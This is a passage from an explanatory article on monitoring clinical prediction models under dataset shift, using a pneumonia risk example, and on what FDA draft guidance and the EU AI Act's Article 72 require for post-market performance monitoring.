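This problem is more dangerous in the pneumonia model. If the hospital stopped sending asthmatic patients to intensive care, the same kinds of patients would still arrive with the same records. In the invented example, the model would continue to assign asthmatics a 7% risk of death when their true risk had risen to 25%.

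If the inputs include an effect of the outcome, we can detect some of these changes, but we may not be able to identify which one occurred. The antibiotic would make test orders vary less, but we could not tell from the inputs alone whether the effect of infection or the testing policy had reversed. Leest and colleagues met a similar problem in week 8 of their churn example. The model's performance dropped sharply as the share of users leaving nearly doubled. Their estimate missed the drop, and they could not establish the cause.

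A monitoring plan therefore needs some outcomes, even if they come late. In the running example, a random sample of about 120 confirmed diagnoses would detect a rise in the error rate from 0.231 to 0.331 four times out of five, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The sample must be random because the diagnoses that arrive first may belong mostly to patients whom doctors tested.

Besides monitoring data, the hospital can watch for events that change the outcome's mechanism, such as a new treatment, a different rule for intensive care or a revised definition of the disease. Somebody at the hospital usually knows when such a change begins. It should trigger a review of the model even when every monitored input is steady.

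### What regulators ask for

In January 2025 the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, published nonbinding draft guidance on devices that use AI. Its section on risk assessment recommends a risk management file that covers the device's whole life, including how to maintain performance over time. It cites an older manufacturing rule under which companies should calculate risks "in both normal and fault conditions". It does not mention causal graphs or worst-case risk under dataset shift, though a manufacturer could reasonably include such an analysis in the file.

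Other parts of the draft address the same causes of failure. The FDA warns that a model may learn to recognise a scanner or clinical site instead of the disease, and that this is hard to detect when the validation data contain the same correlation. The agency considers it appropriate to report performance separately by site and by data collection equipment. According to *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, by the law firm Fenwick, the draft also describes plans to monitor changes in performance and possible causes, such as shifts in the inputs.

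The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a top priority for fiscal year 2027, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. In August, the FDA (2026) had also asked for comments on how to monitor generative AI medical devices after they reach the market.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale. Under *Article 72* (AI Act Service Desk, text as amended up to July 2026), providers must follow a written plan to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. The article does not prescribe a method of analysis or require a causal graph. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027.
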